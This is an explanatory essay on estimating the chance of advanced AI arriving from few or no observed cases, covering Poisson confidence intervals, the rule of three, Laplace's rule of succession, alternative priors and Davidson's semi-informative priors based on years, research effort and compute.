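# Estimating how often advanced AI arises from very few observed cases

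## What counts as a case, and what a few cases can show

Base-rate forecasting estimates the chance of an event from how often similar events have happened before. For example, an insurer who knows little about a new driver can set a price based on how many drivers of that age crashed last year. Forecasters have tried to do the same for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a long study for the funder Open Philanthropy, uses a similar definition. The insurer has thousands of crashes to count, but AI forecasters have either no past cases or a few that people disagree about.

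The number of observed cases depends on the definition of AGI. If AGI requires human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, the count is still zero. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and uses this strict definition, expects AGI in two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Under looser definitions, people have argued for years about whether AGI has arrived. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points out that some older definitions put its arrival several years in the past. Measurement can't settle the question because there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

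The forecaster has to fix a definition before counting cases. An *AI creation event* is the building of a system that meets a stated definition of advanced AI. The count therefore depends on which definition is used. Davidson's includes a condition on price, so a program that could do everything a lawyer does, but at fifty times a lawyer's fee, would not count.

A *reference class* is the set of past events that a forecaster considers similar enough to the event in question to base a forecast on. The *base rate* is the frequency of the outcome within that class. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, suggests earlier technological revolutions, biological evolution and rapid scientific advances such as gene editing as possible classes for AI. It also describes a simple method that uses the average of three to five past cases as a baseline.

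A frequency also needs a denominator. *Exposure* is the amount of time, effort or other opportunity over which someone counted the events. An airline with two crashes in a thousand flights has a much higher crash rate than one with two in ten million. Epidemiologists usually measure exposure in time. *Poisson Rate Confidence Interval*, from the manual for the statistics package StatsDirect, defines an incidence rate as the number of events divided by the time at risk. For AI, most people start with calendar years, but years of researchers' work or amounts of computing power would also do, and the choice can change the answer a lot.

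Forecasting from a record of similar cases is called the *outside view*, a term Davidson takes from Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The *inside view* starts from how the particular case works, which for AI includes what current systems can do, what they still get wrong, and what the laboratories plan to build next. Davidson illustrates the outside view with somebody who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth meeting that most people take as the start of AI research. Once a year this person learns how many researchers there are, how much computing power they use, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asks what this person should expect for the next fifteen years. No real forecaster is so ignorant, but the answer gives a starting point that a forecaster can revise using everything the isolated person has missed.

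### Timing, frequency and possibility

People who talk about "the base rate of AGI" may be asking when the first AI creation event will come, how many will follow in each year after it, or how often a process of this kind succeeds at all. Evidence that helps answer one of these questions is often useless for another.

An estimate of when an event will first happen uses evidence from a period in which it could have happened but did not. The estimate can be a yearly probability or a date.

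A forecaster can learn almost nothing from that chance per year about how many events will follow the first. Inventors failed for decades to build a working aeroplane before the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Even a statistician who had carefully measured those failures could not have predicted how many people would be building aeroplanes in 1913, because by then builders knew that it could be done and roughly how. Something similar presumably holds for AGI, since developers will have a working example to copy only after the first system is built.

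How often a process of this kind ever succeeds is a proportion of whole processes, such as the share of ambitious research programmes that reach their goal, or the share of planets with life that ever produce something that does mathematics. The waiting question instead concerns the chance of success per year. A forecaster could know that half of such programmes succeed and have no idea whether success takes ten years or three hundred. Nor can a forecaster infer the proportion from a model of the wait. If the chance per year is constant and greater than zero, success is certain eventually, so anyone who models the wait with a constant rate has already assumed that AGI is possible. A forecaster who doubts that has to include the doubt separately, as Davidson does by reserving some probability for AGI never arriving.

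### The available samples

The direct record covers about seventy years of AI research, from 1956 to 2026, and contains no events under the strict definition. Outside AI, human evolution is the one known case in which human-level intelligence arose by any route. Its exposure is enormous, but anyone counting cases must live on a planet where the process succeeded. Economic history supplies two or three transformations, such as the coming of farming and industry, after which the world economy grew at a quite different pace. Forecasters who want more cases have to count smaller things, such as the dozens of research insights that moved AI forward or mathematical conjectures that were later proved.

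The larger samples contain events that are less like building an AGI. Fifty solved conjectures would give a fairly precise estimate of how fast mathematicians solve conjectures, but they wouldn't show that AGI belongs in the same class. Choosing a class well is a hard problem. Even if a forecaster solved it and had a class that everybody accepts, with two events in it, there would still be the question of how much he could learn from those two events.

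### What a small count rules out

The standard tool here is the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events turn up when they occur independently of one another and at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ per year and the exposure is *T* years, the expected count is μ = λ*T*, and the probability of seeing exactly *k* events is

P(*k*) = μ^*k* · e^(−μ) / *k*!

If the expected count is 5, for example, two or fewer events occur about one time in eight. A forecaster who has seen two events therefore cannot rule out 5 as the true expected count, because a result that low would be only slightly unusual.

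An exact 95% confidence interval applies this reasoning in both directions. Course notes from McGill University (2015) define the upper limit as the expected count at which the chance of seeing the observed number of events or fewer is only 2.5%, and the lower limit as the expected count at which the chance of seeing that number or more is only 2.5%. After *x* events, the lower limit is half the 2.5% point of the chi-squared distribution with 2*x* degrees of freedom, and the upper limit is half the 97.5% point with 2*x* + 2. The limits below come from a McMaster University course page, *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution*, and the last column is calculated by division.

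| Events seen | Lower limit of expected count | Upper limit of expected count | Upper limit divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.69 | no finite ratio |
| 1 | 0.025 | 5.57 | about 220 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 7.22 | about 30 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 8.77 | about 14 |
| 6 | 2.20 | 13.06 | about 6 |

McMaster University shows that these intervals contain the true value more than 95% of the time, so they are slightly wider than they need to be. But the extra width accounts for little of the uncertainty in the rate, which spans a factor of two hundred after one event and still a factor of six after six events. Astronomers have the same problem when an instrument records only a few counts, and *Confidence Limits for Small Numbers of Events in Astrophysical Data* (1986) provides tables of such intervals.

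Dividing an expected count by the exposure gives a rate. Someone who counts farming and industry as the great economic transformations has roughly two events in 10,000 years, so the obvious estimate is one event per 5,000 years. Dividing the limits 0.24 and 7.22 by 10,000 gives a range from one event per 41,000 years to one per 1,400. The chance of another event in the next century could then be a quarter of one percent or 7%, and two events are too few to tell which. If the forecaster also counts a doubtful third case, the low end of the range rises from one event per 41,000 years to one per 16,000. The lowest rate that fits the record can therefore more than double depending on what historians call a transformation.

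The interval in the table depends on generous assumptions. The calculation assumes that the rate stayed the same for ten millennia, although the number of people who might have started a transformation grew enormously in that time. It also treats the events as independent. If farming made industry possible, the two events provide less information than two unrelated events would, and the interval should be wider.

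### No events at all

When the count is zero, the lower limit is also zero, so a forecaster can get only an upper limit from the record. Doctors regularly face this problem, since a new operation or drug often has no recorded complications simply because few patients have received it. They use a shortcut called the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) states that if a complication has not occurred in *n* patients, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/*n*.

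The reasoning takes a few lines. If each trial has a chance *p* of producing the event, then *n* trials all pass without it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Look for the value of *p* at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance. That means solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, or *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. (The table above has 3.69 where the rule has 3, because a two-sided interval keeps half of its 5% for the lower end. With no events there is no lower end to guard, and the rule spends the full 5% on the ceiling.)

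If each calendar year since 1956 counts as one trial for AI, seventy years without success put a ceiling of 3/70, or about 4%, on the annual probability of AGI. At that rate, the probability of AGI within the next ten years would be about 35%. The record is therefore compatible with any ten-year probability between 0 and 35%, a range that includes nearly every view except confidence that AGI is imminent.

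Seventy years without advanced AI is strong evidence against a high annual chance of success, but it does little to distinguish between low ones. If the chance had been 10% a year, the probability of seventy straight years of failure would have been less than one in a thousand, so the record effectively rules that rate out. The probability is about 49% at 1% a year and 93% at 0.1% a year. Those two rates give chances for next year that differ by a factor of ten, yet the entire history of the field favours the lower one by odds of less than two to one.

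The ceiling given by the rule of three is easy to mistake for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes an example from drug regulation. Some side effects never appear in a drug's trials and are discovered only once it is on sale. Under regulatory guidance, companies are meant to assign these a frequency by the rule of three. The official frequency of such a side effect can therefore be higher than its real one. A forecaster would make the same mistake by saying that AGI has a 4% chance of arriving each year because it has not arrived for seventy years.

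The figure of 35% also depends on the unit of exposure. Counting 840 months instead of seventy years doesn't change it, because the ceiling per month is proportionally lower, but counting research effort instead of time changes it a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that the amount of AI research doubled every decade, from one unit in the first decade to 64 in the seventh. That makes 127 units so far, all without success. If the doubling continues, the next decade will contain 128 units, slightly more than all the previous decades combined. Under the rule of three, the ceiling on expected events is three for the exposure so far, and therefore about three for the next ten years. This raises the ceiling on the ten-year chance from 35% to 95%, although the number of observed successes is still zero.

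### Prior and posterior

A confidence interval gives the range of rates that fit the observed cases reasonably well. It does not rank those rates or provide the single number that someone making a decision would want. To get that number, a forecaster needs a *prior*, a probability distribution over the unknown rate that expresses what they thought before taking the observed cases into account. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the observations to produce an updated distribution, the *posterior*.

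For a yes-or-no event, the usual choice of prior is the beta distribution, mostly because the arithmetic is easy. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior has a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*), and a forecaster who holds it behaves as if he had already seen *a* successes in *a* + *b* trials. If he then observes *r* successes in *n* real trials, he adds them to the imaginary ones to get Beta(*a* + *r*, *b* + *n* − *r*). When *n* is large, the real trials outweigh the imaginary ones, which is why a textbook chapter called *What NOT to do when considering priors* can advise students not to worry too much about the prior.

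After seventy trials without a success, the estimate still depends heavily on the prior. In 1956, one person might have put the chance of AGI in the first year at about 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 1,000, with priors of Beta(1, 99) and Beta(1, 999). After seventy failures, the first person's estimate falls to 1 in 170 and the second's to 1 in 1,070. The estimates began a factor of ten apart and still differ by a factor of about six. After 10,000 failures they would nearly agree, at 1 in 10,100 and 1 in 11,000, but with one trial a year that would take 10,000 years.

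*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses medical examples to study how to estimate a risk when no cases have been observed. In one example, radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent reacts badly. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old one. But a radiologist would hardly have expected a risk that high even before the first patient. If she expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and was 95% sure that its risk was below 0.75%, her prior is roughly Beta(0.042, 27.96). After the 167 patients, she estimates the risk at 0.022% and is 95% sure that it is below 0.11%, a sixteenth of the rule-of-three limit. Both calculations use the same patients, so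 the difference comes entirely from what she believed beforehand.

Statisticians have proposed several priors that are meant to contain no opinion. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every possible rate as equally likely, and Laplace's rule of succession, the oldest formula for this kind of problem, follows from it. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight on rates near 0 and near 1. With plenty of data the choice between them makes no difference, but after seventy failures and no successes, the Jeffreys prior gives the next year about half the chance of success that the uniform prior gives it. Kerman notes that the effect of such default priors is most conspicuous when no event has occurred, and gives an extreme example. If *a* and *b* have the same very small value, a single failed trial leaves the forecaster all but certain that success practically never happens, even though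 some authors have presented this prior as uninformative. Winkler and colleagues object to the whole family because each of these priors puts half of its probability on rates above 50%. No sensible person believes that of a drug reaction, or believed it of AGI in 1956.

Whether the top of the range is a cautious estimate depends on what it is used for. Winkler and colleagues came to the subject because Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she was really ill depended on the test's rate of false alarms, of which there had so far been none. Using the "conservative" rule-of-three ceiling for that rate, the chance came out at 1.8%. A prior based on what medical experts knew about the test gave 5.3%, almost three times as high. The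 ceiling had made the illness look less likely by assuming more false alarms. Likewise, using a ceiling of 4% a year for AGI is prudent for someone preparing for its dangers but reckless for someone whose retirement plan depends on the wealth it will bring.

Davidson found that decades of failure to build AGI are weaker evidence against its coming soon than sceptics might assume, because the estimate also depends heavily on the prior. In his framework, the 64 years of failure on record when he wrote cannot alone bring the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. To justify a lower figure, a forecaster has to defend having expected, before AI research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

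## No success in seventy years: Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. This is the *sunrise problem*. The simplest answer is the share of past days on which the sun rose, but that gives 100% after only three days, which is too few to justify certainty. A forecaster looking at the record of AI research has the same problem in reverse. The share of past years in which somebody built AGI is zero, but it would be rash to conclude that nobody ever will.

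Laplace assumed that each day has the same chance *p* of a sunrise, and that someone who knows nothing about *p* should start from the uniform prior, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. For AGI the trials are years and all of them have failed, which makes the derivation short. If *p* is the chance of success in one trial, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Since the forecaster doesn't know *p*, he averages this over all its possible values:

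P(*n* failures in a row) = ∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1)

By the same formula, the probability of *n* + 1 failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing this by the probability of *n* failures in a row, 1/(*n* + 1), gives the probability that the next trial fails after *n* failures, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The next trial therefore succeeds with probability 1/(*n* + 2). If *s* of the *n* trials succeeded, a similar calculation gives (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. The forecaster behaves as if he had seen one success and one failure before the trials began.

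Laplace assumed the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years and calculated odds of about 1.8 million to one that it would rise again. He added that the odds were far higher for anyone who understood what makes day follow night. Most of the problems with applying his rule to AGI come from ignoring this kind of knowledge about the underlying process.

### The forecast for AGI

Davidson treats each calendar year since the Dartmouth meeting of 1956 as a trial. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the rule gave AGI a chance of 1/66 in 2021. For a longer period, the forecaster multiplies together the chances of failure in each year, lowering his estimate of success a little after every new failure. For 2021 to 2036 the product is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 65/81, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 1 − 65/81, or about 20%. (One formula in Davidson's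 shorter summary has the number of trials plus 1 in the denominator. This is a misprint for plus 2, which his worked examples use.)

Davidson's count stops in 2020. If nobody builds AGI before the end of 2026, there will be seventy failures, and the rule will give a probability of 1/72 for 2027 and 1 − 71/81, or about 12%, for the ten years from 2027 to 2036. This is lower than the earlier 20% mostly because the period is ten years instead of sixteen. Over sixteen years, seventy failures would still give 18%, so six more years without AGI would lower the forecast only slightly.

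Laplace's rule gives a single estimate, whereas the rule of three gave only an upper limit of 35% for ten years. That estimate may not be believable, however.

### Even odds in the first year

Before any trials, the formula gives 1/2. Somebody using it in 1956 would have put the chance of AGI in the first year of research at 50%, and the chance within ten years at 1 − 1/11, or 91%. Davidson rejects the rule mainly for this reason, since highly ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The organisers of the Dartmouth meeting were optimists, but in their proposal they predicted only that a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on one or more of the field's problems in one summer, which is much less than AGI.

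*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a later post by the same author, applies the rule to other events that had never happened. When the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power in 1949, the rule would have put the chance of a nuclear war in the following year at 50%. In 2003, it would have given a 50% chance that the Gherkin, a newly completed office tower in London, would collapse within a year.

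The uniform prior excludes everything people know about the subject. Davidson remarks in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* that Laplace's rule would give the same forecast if "AGI" were replaced with "building a ladder to the moon" or "touching a goat."

Seventy years without success have removed only some of the initial optimism. A forecaster who put the annual chance of success at 1 in 100 in 1956 would now put it at 1 in 170, while Laplace's rule still gives 1 in 72.

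The rule's optimism can also make a forecast too low. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and uses Laplace's rule for the other 80%. The rule gives seventy failures in a row a probability of only 1/71, but they are certain if AGI is impossible. By Bayes' rule, his confidence that AGI is impossible rises from 20% to about 95%, and his forecast for 2027 to 2036 falls below 1%. If he had instead started with a 1 in 100 chance of success in the first year, assuming AGI is possible, the failures would have been much less surprising. He would now be about 30% confident that AGI is impossible and would give it a 4% chance of arriving in those ten years.

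### Years, months or decades

The rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success however long a trial lasts, and nothing about AI research makes a year the natural length for a trial. Davidson finds that using two-year trials instead of one-year trials lowers the chance of AGI in the first ten years from 91% to 83%. Monthly trials raise it to 99%, because the forecaster has given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first month.

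The choice of trial length makes little difference to the forecast from 2027. Counting seven failed decades gives a chance of 1/9, or 11%, for the next decade, while counting 840 failed months gives 12.5% for the next 120 months. The arbitrary length of a trial is therefore not a good enough reason to dismiss the figure of 12%. The choice matters most when the record is short, and this dependence is a flaw in a method that is supposed to contain no opinion.

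Laplace's rule also assumes that every trial has the same chance of success. A commenter on *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* objects that technology presumably improves over time and makes AGI more likely. The rule lowers the forecast by the same formula after every year without AGI, whether researchers were stuck or made enormous progress.

### The Jeffreys and Haldane priors

A forecaster who wants to stay neutral doesn't have to use the uniform prior. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects that this prior treats a chance of success between 0 and 0.0001 as no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457. Many real processes succeed only in rare edge cases, so their chances of success fall in the first range, but it is hard to think of a reason for a chance to fall in the second.

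The uniform prior also depends on the scale. A prior that is uniform over probabilities is not uniform over odds, although odds express the same information. A commenter on *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that the Jeffreys prior is meant to avoid this. Jeffreys's method gives the same beliefs whichever scale is used.

The Haldane prior, Beta(0, 0), is uniform over the logarithm of the odds and puts practically all its weight near 0 and 1. After *s* successes in *n* trials, its estimate for the next trial is *s*/*n*, the share of past successes. It isn't a true probability distribution, because its total weight is infinite and stays infinite until the forecaster has seen at least one success and one failure. The Haldane figures below are the limits of the figures from Beta(*a*, *a*) as *a* shrinks to 0. Davidson gives the early figures for the other two priors, and the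 rest are calculated.

| Prior | AGI in the first year | AGI in the first ten years | AGI in 2027, after seventy failures | AGI from 2027 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (Laplace) | 50% | 91% | 1.4% | 12% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 82% | 0.7% | 6% |
| Haldane | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

These priors are all meant to express ignorance, but after seventy years without success their forecasts range from 12% to zero because they differ in how quickly failures lower the forecast. Under the Haldane prior, one year of failure lowers it to zero. All three priors start at 50%, so switching from Laplace's to Jeffreys' lowers the forecast without correcting the starting point that made Laplace's forecast too high.

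### A version that does not depend on the unit

In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, written for the AI trends research organisation Epoch, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) wanted to stop the rule's estimates from depending on the length of a trial. They illustrate the problem with two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. Ada counts one failed trial of a decade and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3. Byron counts ten failed trials of a year and puts the same chance at 11/21, or 52%. They disagree because they started from different beliefs. Before seeing any data, Ada gave a quiet decade a chance of 1/2, while Byron's yearly trials implied a chance of only 1/11.

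Sevilla and Erdil do away with trials and assume that events arrive at an unknown constant rate λ, as in the Poisson model. They then look for a prior that stays the same when the forecaster switches from years to days, and only a prior proportional to 1/λ does so. It gives equal weight to a rate between one event in ten years and one in a hundred, and to a rate between one in a hundred and one in a thousand. After *S* events in *T* years, the probability of no event in the next *t* years is

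(1 + *t*/*T*)^(−*S*)

With no events so far, *S* is 0 and the formula gives 1 for any *t*, so the event never happens. This is the Haldane result again. For this case Sevilla and Erdil go back to Laplace's rule and divide the record into shorter and shorter trials. The probability of no event then approaches

1/(1 + *t*/*T*)

They get the same result from a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction based on computer programs. This amounts to adding one imaginary success to the record. For consistency, they recommend adding it even when there are real events, which changes the exponent to −(*S* + 1). If the record begins with the first known event, the exponent goes back to −*S*, because that event was bound to be in the record and so provides no information about the rate.

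With *T* = 70 and *t* = 10, the chance of AGI from 2027 to 2036 is 12.5%, whether the forecaster counts in years or days. The new rule therefore fixes one of the two faults. It still has the other, because after a single year of failed AI research it gives a 91% chance of success in the next ten years. Sevilla and Erdil say that their rule is as aggressive as Laplace's, and that it works worst when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

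The choice of rule quickly matters less as observed events accumulate. For example, Sevilla and Erdil estimate the chance that Chile will have another earthquake of magnitude 8 or more before 2030. With data from the last three such earthquakes, the 1/λ prior gives 62% and Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 76%. With data from fourteen, going back to 1906, the 1/λ prior gives 55.6% and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives 60.5%. For AGI there are no events to count, so the prior still strongly influences the estimate.

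### Seventy years so far, seventy more to go

After *n* failures, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance that the next *n* + 1 trials will also fail. After seventy years without AGI, it would thus give even odds that AGI will still not have arrived by the end of 2097. Davidson's rough summary of the rule is that something that has been happening for X years should continue for another X years on average. "On average" must mean the median here, since the mean wait under this rule is infinite.

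People reach the same conclusion in other ways. The Lindy effect is the idea that the longer a book or custom has lasted, the longer it will probably continue to last. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made a similar argument about the Berlin Wall, which he visited in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that his visit came at a random moment in the Wall's life, so there was a 50% chance that it came during the middle half of that life. In that case, the Wall would stand for another one-third to three times its current age, or 2⅔ to 24 years, a range that included the 20 years it actually remained standing.

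By Gott's argument, the chance that something of age *T* lasts at least another *t* years is *T*/(*T* + *t*). Sevilla and Erdil's formula for a record with no events is the same. For the seventy-year search for AGI, it gives a 50% chance that success is between 23 and 210 years away.

The weak point in Gott's argument is its assumption that somebody is equally likely to ask how long is left in any year of the search. Far more people ask about AGI now than did in 1960. Suppose that their number doubles every ten years, and that a forecaster regards himself as a random one of them. About half of all the people who ask before AGI arrives will then ask in the last ten years, so his median wait is ten years rather than seventy.

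Davidson uses the example of a new building to object to this whole style of reasoning. If the building has stood for a month, it would be silly to guess that it will stand for only about another month, because buildings typically stand for many years. He thinks the rule is sound only when a thing's past duration is the main reason for expecting it to last.

*Laplace's rule of succession argument for AI timelines*, a page on Issa Rice's personal wiki, Issawiki, disagrees with this use of the example. According to Rice, someone estimating how long a building will stand should use the evidence from every other building he knows about. If he had never seen a building before, guessing another month would be wrong but reasonable, because with so little data any other method would get it wrong too.

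This is a fair defence of Laplace's rule for a person who is that ignorant, but it doesn't help much with AGI, because Davidson and Rice agree that a forecaster who knows of similar cases should use them. Although nobody in 1956 had seen an attempt to build AGI, plenty of people knew from other very difficult projects in science and engineering that success usually took much longer than a year.

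## Correcting the zero count with historical analogies: Davidson's model

Davidson keeps most of Laplace's rule but replaces its 50% chance of success in the first year with one the forecaster chooses by looking at how long other ambitious projects took. He calls the resulting forecast a *semi-informative prior*. Like the forecast of the person isolated since 1956, it leaves out how capable AI systems have become.

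### The four inputs

As in Laplace's rule, every trial has the same unknown chance *p* of producing AGI, and a beta distribution describes the forecaster's uncertainty about *p*. Two numbers fix that distribution. The *first-trial probability*, written 1/*N*, is the chance of success he gives the first trial before seeing any results. The number of *virtual successes*, *v*, sets how fast failures lower that chance. The prior counts as *v* successes in *vN* imaginary trials, so after *n* real failures the chance that the next trial succeeds is

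*v*/(*vN* + *n*) = 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1. If *N* is 300 and *v* is 1, the 64 failures through 2020 lower the annual chance from 1/300 to 1/364.

In the denominator, *N* represents the forecaster's doubt before anyone tried to build AGI, and *n*/*v* represents the doubt added by failed attempts. While *N* is much larger than *n*/*v*, the forecast depends mostly on a judgment about how hard AGI looked in 1956.

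With one virtual success, the chance of AGI within the first *Y* trials is *Y*/(*N* + *Y* − 1), which reaches 50% after *N* − 1 trials. A forecaster who chooses 1/300 would therefore, in 1956, have given AGI an even chance of arriving within 299 years, or by 2255.

Davidson chooses *v*, the number of virtual successes, by judging which updates look sensible. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and fifty years pass without success. With one virtual success, the estimate falls to 1/150. With 0.1 it falls to 1/600, which he considers far too large an update, because fifty failures are no great surprise at odds of 1 in 100 a year. With ten it falls only to 1/105, which he considers too small. He settles on a range from 0.5 to 1. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report, suggested a more principled way to choose. If AGI clearly belonged to one class of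 projects of similar difficulty, a forecaster could be confident of how hard it is and should use a high *v*. But AGI loosely resembles several classes that differ a lot, which favours a low *v*. The choice matters little if the first-trial probability is small. At 1/300, halving *v* from 1 to 0.5 lowers the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

The third input is the date from which failures count. The obvious choice is 1956, but one could argue for 2000, around when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, this change raises the forecast for 2036 from 8.9% to 12%. One could also start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then. Counting every year since 5000 BC as a full trial gives about 0.2%, almost regardless of the first-trial probability. Davidson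 objects that a year in the Bronze Age brought far less technological progress than a year in the twentieth century. When he weights the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 amount to 139 to 220 modern years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, including these weighted years lowers the forecast from 4.2% to about 3%.

The last input is the definition of a trial, which can be a calendar year or some amount of research or computing.

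### From reference classes to a first-trial probability

The first-trial probability matters most, and Davidson gets it from four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-trial probability per calendar year | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | above 1/3000; estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | most |
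| Technology that transforms work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat |
| Other transformative technologies that researchers are pursuing now | below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least |

For the first class, he asks what chance a serious field should have of reaching one of its central aims within a century. He thinks an answer below 3% would be unreasonable. Putting 3% and 100 years into the formula for the first *Y* trials gives an *N* of a little over 3,000, which sets the lower limit. A cautious estimate of 25% within a century gives 1/300, and an optimistic one of 50% within fifty years gives about 1/50.

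The second class supplies an upper limit, because AGI can't be more likely than transformative technology in general. Davidson counts two past examples of such technology. The third class is a check on the method. If AGI gets a decent chance because it is the goal of a scientific field, other fields' grand goals should get one too, and a generous forecaster could predict too many world-changing inventions. Davidson guesses that researchers are pursuing ten such technologies and expects fewer than half of one to arrive per decade, so he sets a limit of 1/100. The conjectures give a direct estimate, based on how long mathematicians took to prove them.

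Davidson combines the four by judgement, without a formula, into a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. None of the limits is strict, and the top of the range is above the 1/130 he derived from transformative technologies. He says others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. His own lower limit from transformative technologies varies by a factor of three. It is 1/1000 instead of 1/3000 in his shorter summary, where he asks for at least a 5% chance of success in the first fifty years.

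At the low end, tripling the input nearly triples the forecast. The table shows the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, with one virtual success and calendar years counted from 1956. The middle column gives Davidson's results, and the last column applies his formula to seventy failures, assuming that nobody builds AGI before the end of 2026.

| First-trial probability | Forecast from the end of 2020 | Forecast from the end of 2026 |
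|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The historical analogies therefore provide less evidence than the phrase "reference class" suggests. The most heavily weighted class gives only a sense that serious fields often succeed within decades, and Davidson turns this into a percentage by intuition. The reviewers proposed classes that would lower the number, such as ancient ambitions like immortality and teleportation. But the analogies do make a first-trial probability as low as 1/10,000 hard to defend, because it implies that in 1956 a well-funded field should have been given only about a 1% chance of reaching its main goal within a hundred years.

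### Counting research instead of years

A calendar-year trial gives 1960, when a handful of people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020. Davidson therefore tries a trial based on research effort, which he takes from a standard economic model of technological progress. Let *A* be the level of AI technology, *L* the number of researchers, and δ and φ constants:

d*A*/d*t* = δ · *L* · *A*^φ

The exponent φ describes whether earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder. Evidence from twentieth-century research suggests that it is below 1. In that case, *A* rises as a power of *R*, the total number of researcher-years so far:

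*A* = *k* · *R*^(1/(1 − φ))

A 1% increase in *R* then always raises *A* by the same percentage. If equal percentage increases in technology each have the same unknown chance of producing AGI, each 1% increase in total researcher-years can count as one trial. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years is then the same number of trials as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

Counting each researcher-year as one trial would be simpler. But with the number of researchers growing exponentially, each year would contain a large share of all trials so far, and a forecaster would remain just as hopeful about next year even after a thousand years of failure.

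Davidson converts the 1/300 per year into a chance per unit of research. He assumes that the annual rate applies to a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average growth of American research from 1930 to 2014. In his preferred source, the number of AI papers grows by about 11% a year, so each calendar year of AI research counts as roughly two and a half trials. This gives about 160 failures up to 2020 instead of 64, which lowers the forecast, but it also gives about 40 trials in the next sixteen years instead of 16, which raises the forecast by more. The chance of AGI by 2036 comes to 8%, with a range from 2% to 15%.

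The growth rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Other measures of the field's growth range from 3% to 21% a year, and at 1/300 those extremes give forecasts of 3.2% and 11%.

### Counting computing power

Davidson also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power, or compute, that anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Compute is measured in FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations. His reference point is OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and $4.6 million to train in 2020.

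To assign a probability to each trial, Davidson needs to know what increase in compute is equivalent to a given increase in research. He uses an OpenAI analysis of image recognition, which found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 44 in seven years. The compute needed therefore halved about five and a half times while total researcher-years roughly doubled, so he treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute. In a field with typical growth, compute would then need to rise by about 20% a year to complete one ordinary trial.

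Davidson assumes that a dollar will buy a hundred times more compute in 2036 than in 2020. The largest training run would cost $100 million in his low scenario and $100 billion in his high one. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, these scenarios give forecasts of 7% and 13%, respectively.

He adds three versions that take their numbers from biology:

- In the *lifetime* version, AGI has an even chance of arriving by the time a training run uses as much compute as a human brain does in thirty years, which he puts at 10²⁴ FLOP. This gives 12%, averaged over the two spending scenarios.
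- In the *evolution* version, the even chance comes at 10⁴¹ FLOP, an estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems over evolutionary history. The count of failures begins only at 10²¹ FLOP, about two weeks of a brain's activity, because developers would need to run an AGI for at least that long to test it. This gives about 17%.
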